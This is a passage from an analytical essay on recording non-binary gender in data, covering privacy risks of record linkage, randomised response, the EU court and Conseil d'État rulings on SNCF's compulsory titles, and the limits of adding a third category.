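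Refusing to be counted also has drawbacks. In News Is Out (2024), Catherine D'Ignazio, a professor at MIT and co-author of *Data Feminism*, says that people with power over resources want to see data. Nell Gaither, who runs an organisation for trans people in Texas, collects figures on LGBTQ people in prison while acknowledging that others could use them to do harm. Without such figures, a prison service can claim that there is no problem.

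Binary records can also expose people, so keeping two values is not a safe alternative. In Scientific American, Keyes and a colleague warn that someone might use US census data to identify trans children. Anyone who linked the records of two censuses could spot a child listed as a boy in the first and a girl in the second, even though neither census has a third option. A non-binary adult who answers "female" every time avoids this exposure but is missing from every statistic about non-binary people.

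Keyes and Hoffmann agree that the usual two-valued column erases people, but they also reject the most common remedy. Their argument is most convincing for records that an organisation keeps, links to names and uses for other purposes. It is less convincing for a voluntary survey that researchers use once to check for discrimination and then delete, though respondents would have to trust them to do so.

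Adding random errors to protect privacy makes estimates less precise for a small group than for large ones. Suppose a computer replaces a random quarter of the answers in the invented firm's survey with "woman", "man" or "non-binary", each equally likely. On average, about 17 of the 20 non-binary applicants keep their label, but about 82 women and men are also labelled non-binary. Even after the auditor corrects for this, the errors that protect the 20 applicants from a hostile employer leave the estimate for their group very imprecise.

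### When an organisation may ask

European data protection law deals with this problem by limiting organisations to the information they need. SNCF, France's national railway company, required online ticket buyers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse, representing 64 individuals, complained that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The French data protection authority rejected the complaint in 2021, and the case later reached the EU's highest court.

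On 9 January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the French railway company SNCF's collection of customers' titles (*GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation may collect only the personal data that its purpose requires. SNCF wanted titles so that it could address customers personally, but it can sell a train ticket without them and greet everyone in neutral terms. The court added that a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity may outweigh a company's interest in having the data.

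In July 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the ruling. According to its *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, some services depend on gender, such as sleeping compartments for women travelling alone, but this does not justify asking every passenger for a title. Customers who like "Madame" can still choose it. A Conseil d'État document on the case shows that Mousse had also argued that a forced choice of title breaches the separate rule that personal data must be accurate. The court did not need that argument to decide against the railway.

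TGEU, a campaign group for trans rights, called the judgment "a historic win for non-binary rights". The court let people avoid the question rather than requiring a third title. This outcome is closer to what Keyes wants than to what Strauss and colleagues want.

The judgment does not stop researchers from recording gender. Testing software for discrimination is a different purpose from selling a ticket, and it requires some information about the groups involved. But the same test of necessity applies, and it counts against both guessing every customer's gender from their name and asking a compulsory gender question with five options. A railway that wanted to know whether its software treats non-binary passengers fairly would do better to ask a sample of volunteers and keep their answers out of their customer accounts.

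### Does context defeat every category?

A single permanent entry cannot describe someone whose gender varies with the setting, so a third category may be as wrong as the first two. Strauss and colleagues object to all discrete categories that researchers assume to be stable over time and within each person. Six of the 19 respondents to Dev's survey used more than one set of pronouns and would be hard to place. Dev and colleagues also mention non-binary people who use "they" elsewhere but accept "she" at work, often because they are not open about their gender there.

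Whether a gender entry can be accurate depends on what it is meant to record. A person's gender may not be fixed, but the pronoun they want colleagues to use this year usually is. An audit of one hiring round needs only the gender that applicants had, or that recruiters took them to have, in that round. If a person's gender changes with context, no single column can record it for all purposes, however many values the column allows.

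This also gives a practical reason not to merge records. Suppose a person has asked to be "she" in their employer's files and "they" at their doctor's surgery. If a program links the two files and treats the difference as an error to correct, it will misgender the person at the surgery or expose them at work.

A third box may also be too broad. Dong and Wang point out that a single "non-binary" box merges people who may have little in common, such as someone who is agender and someone who is genderfluid. If the invented firm's software had interviewed two of ten agender applicants and none of ten genderfluid ones, the third box would hide that difference, just as the two-valued column hid all 20 applicants.

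If hiding a difference were enough to erase people, every table that sorts people into groups would erase someone, because any list of groups hides differences within them. A column for "women", for example, also hides the differences between Black and white women. Adding more categories would never fully solve this, and the only alternative would be to stop comparing groups, which would also leave sexism against women undetected.

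The argument against binary coding is better if it claims only that researchers should separate the groups they have reason to think the system treats differently, and state who is missing. They have good reason to separate non-binary people from women and men in a study of software that handles pronouns, titles or forms, because such software often has no option for non-binary people. They have less reason to do so in a study of how recruiters react to the names "Emily" and "Greg". A third category is then a working assumption, which researchers can split, rename or drop when they learn more about who is in it. Two categories could be a working assumption too, but researchers who have already assigned everyone to one of them have no way to find out that the assumption was wrong.
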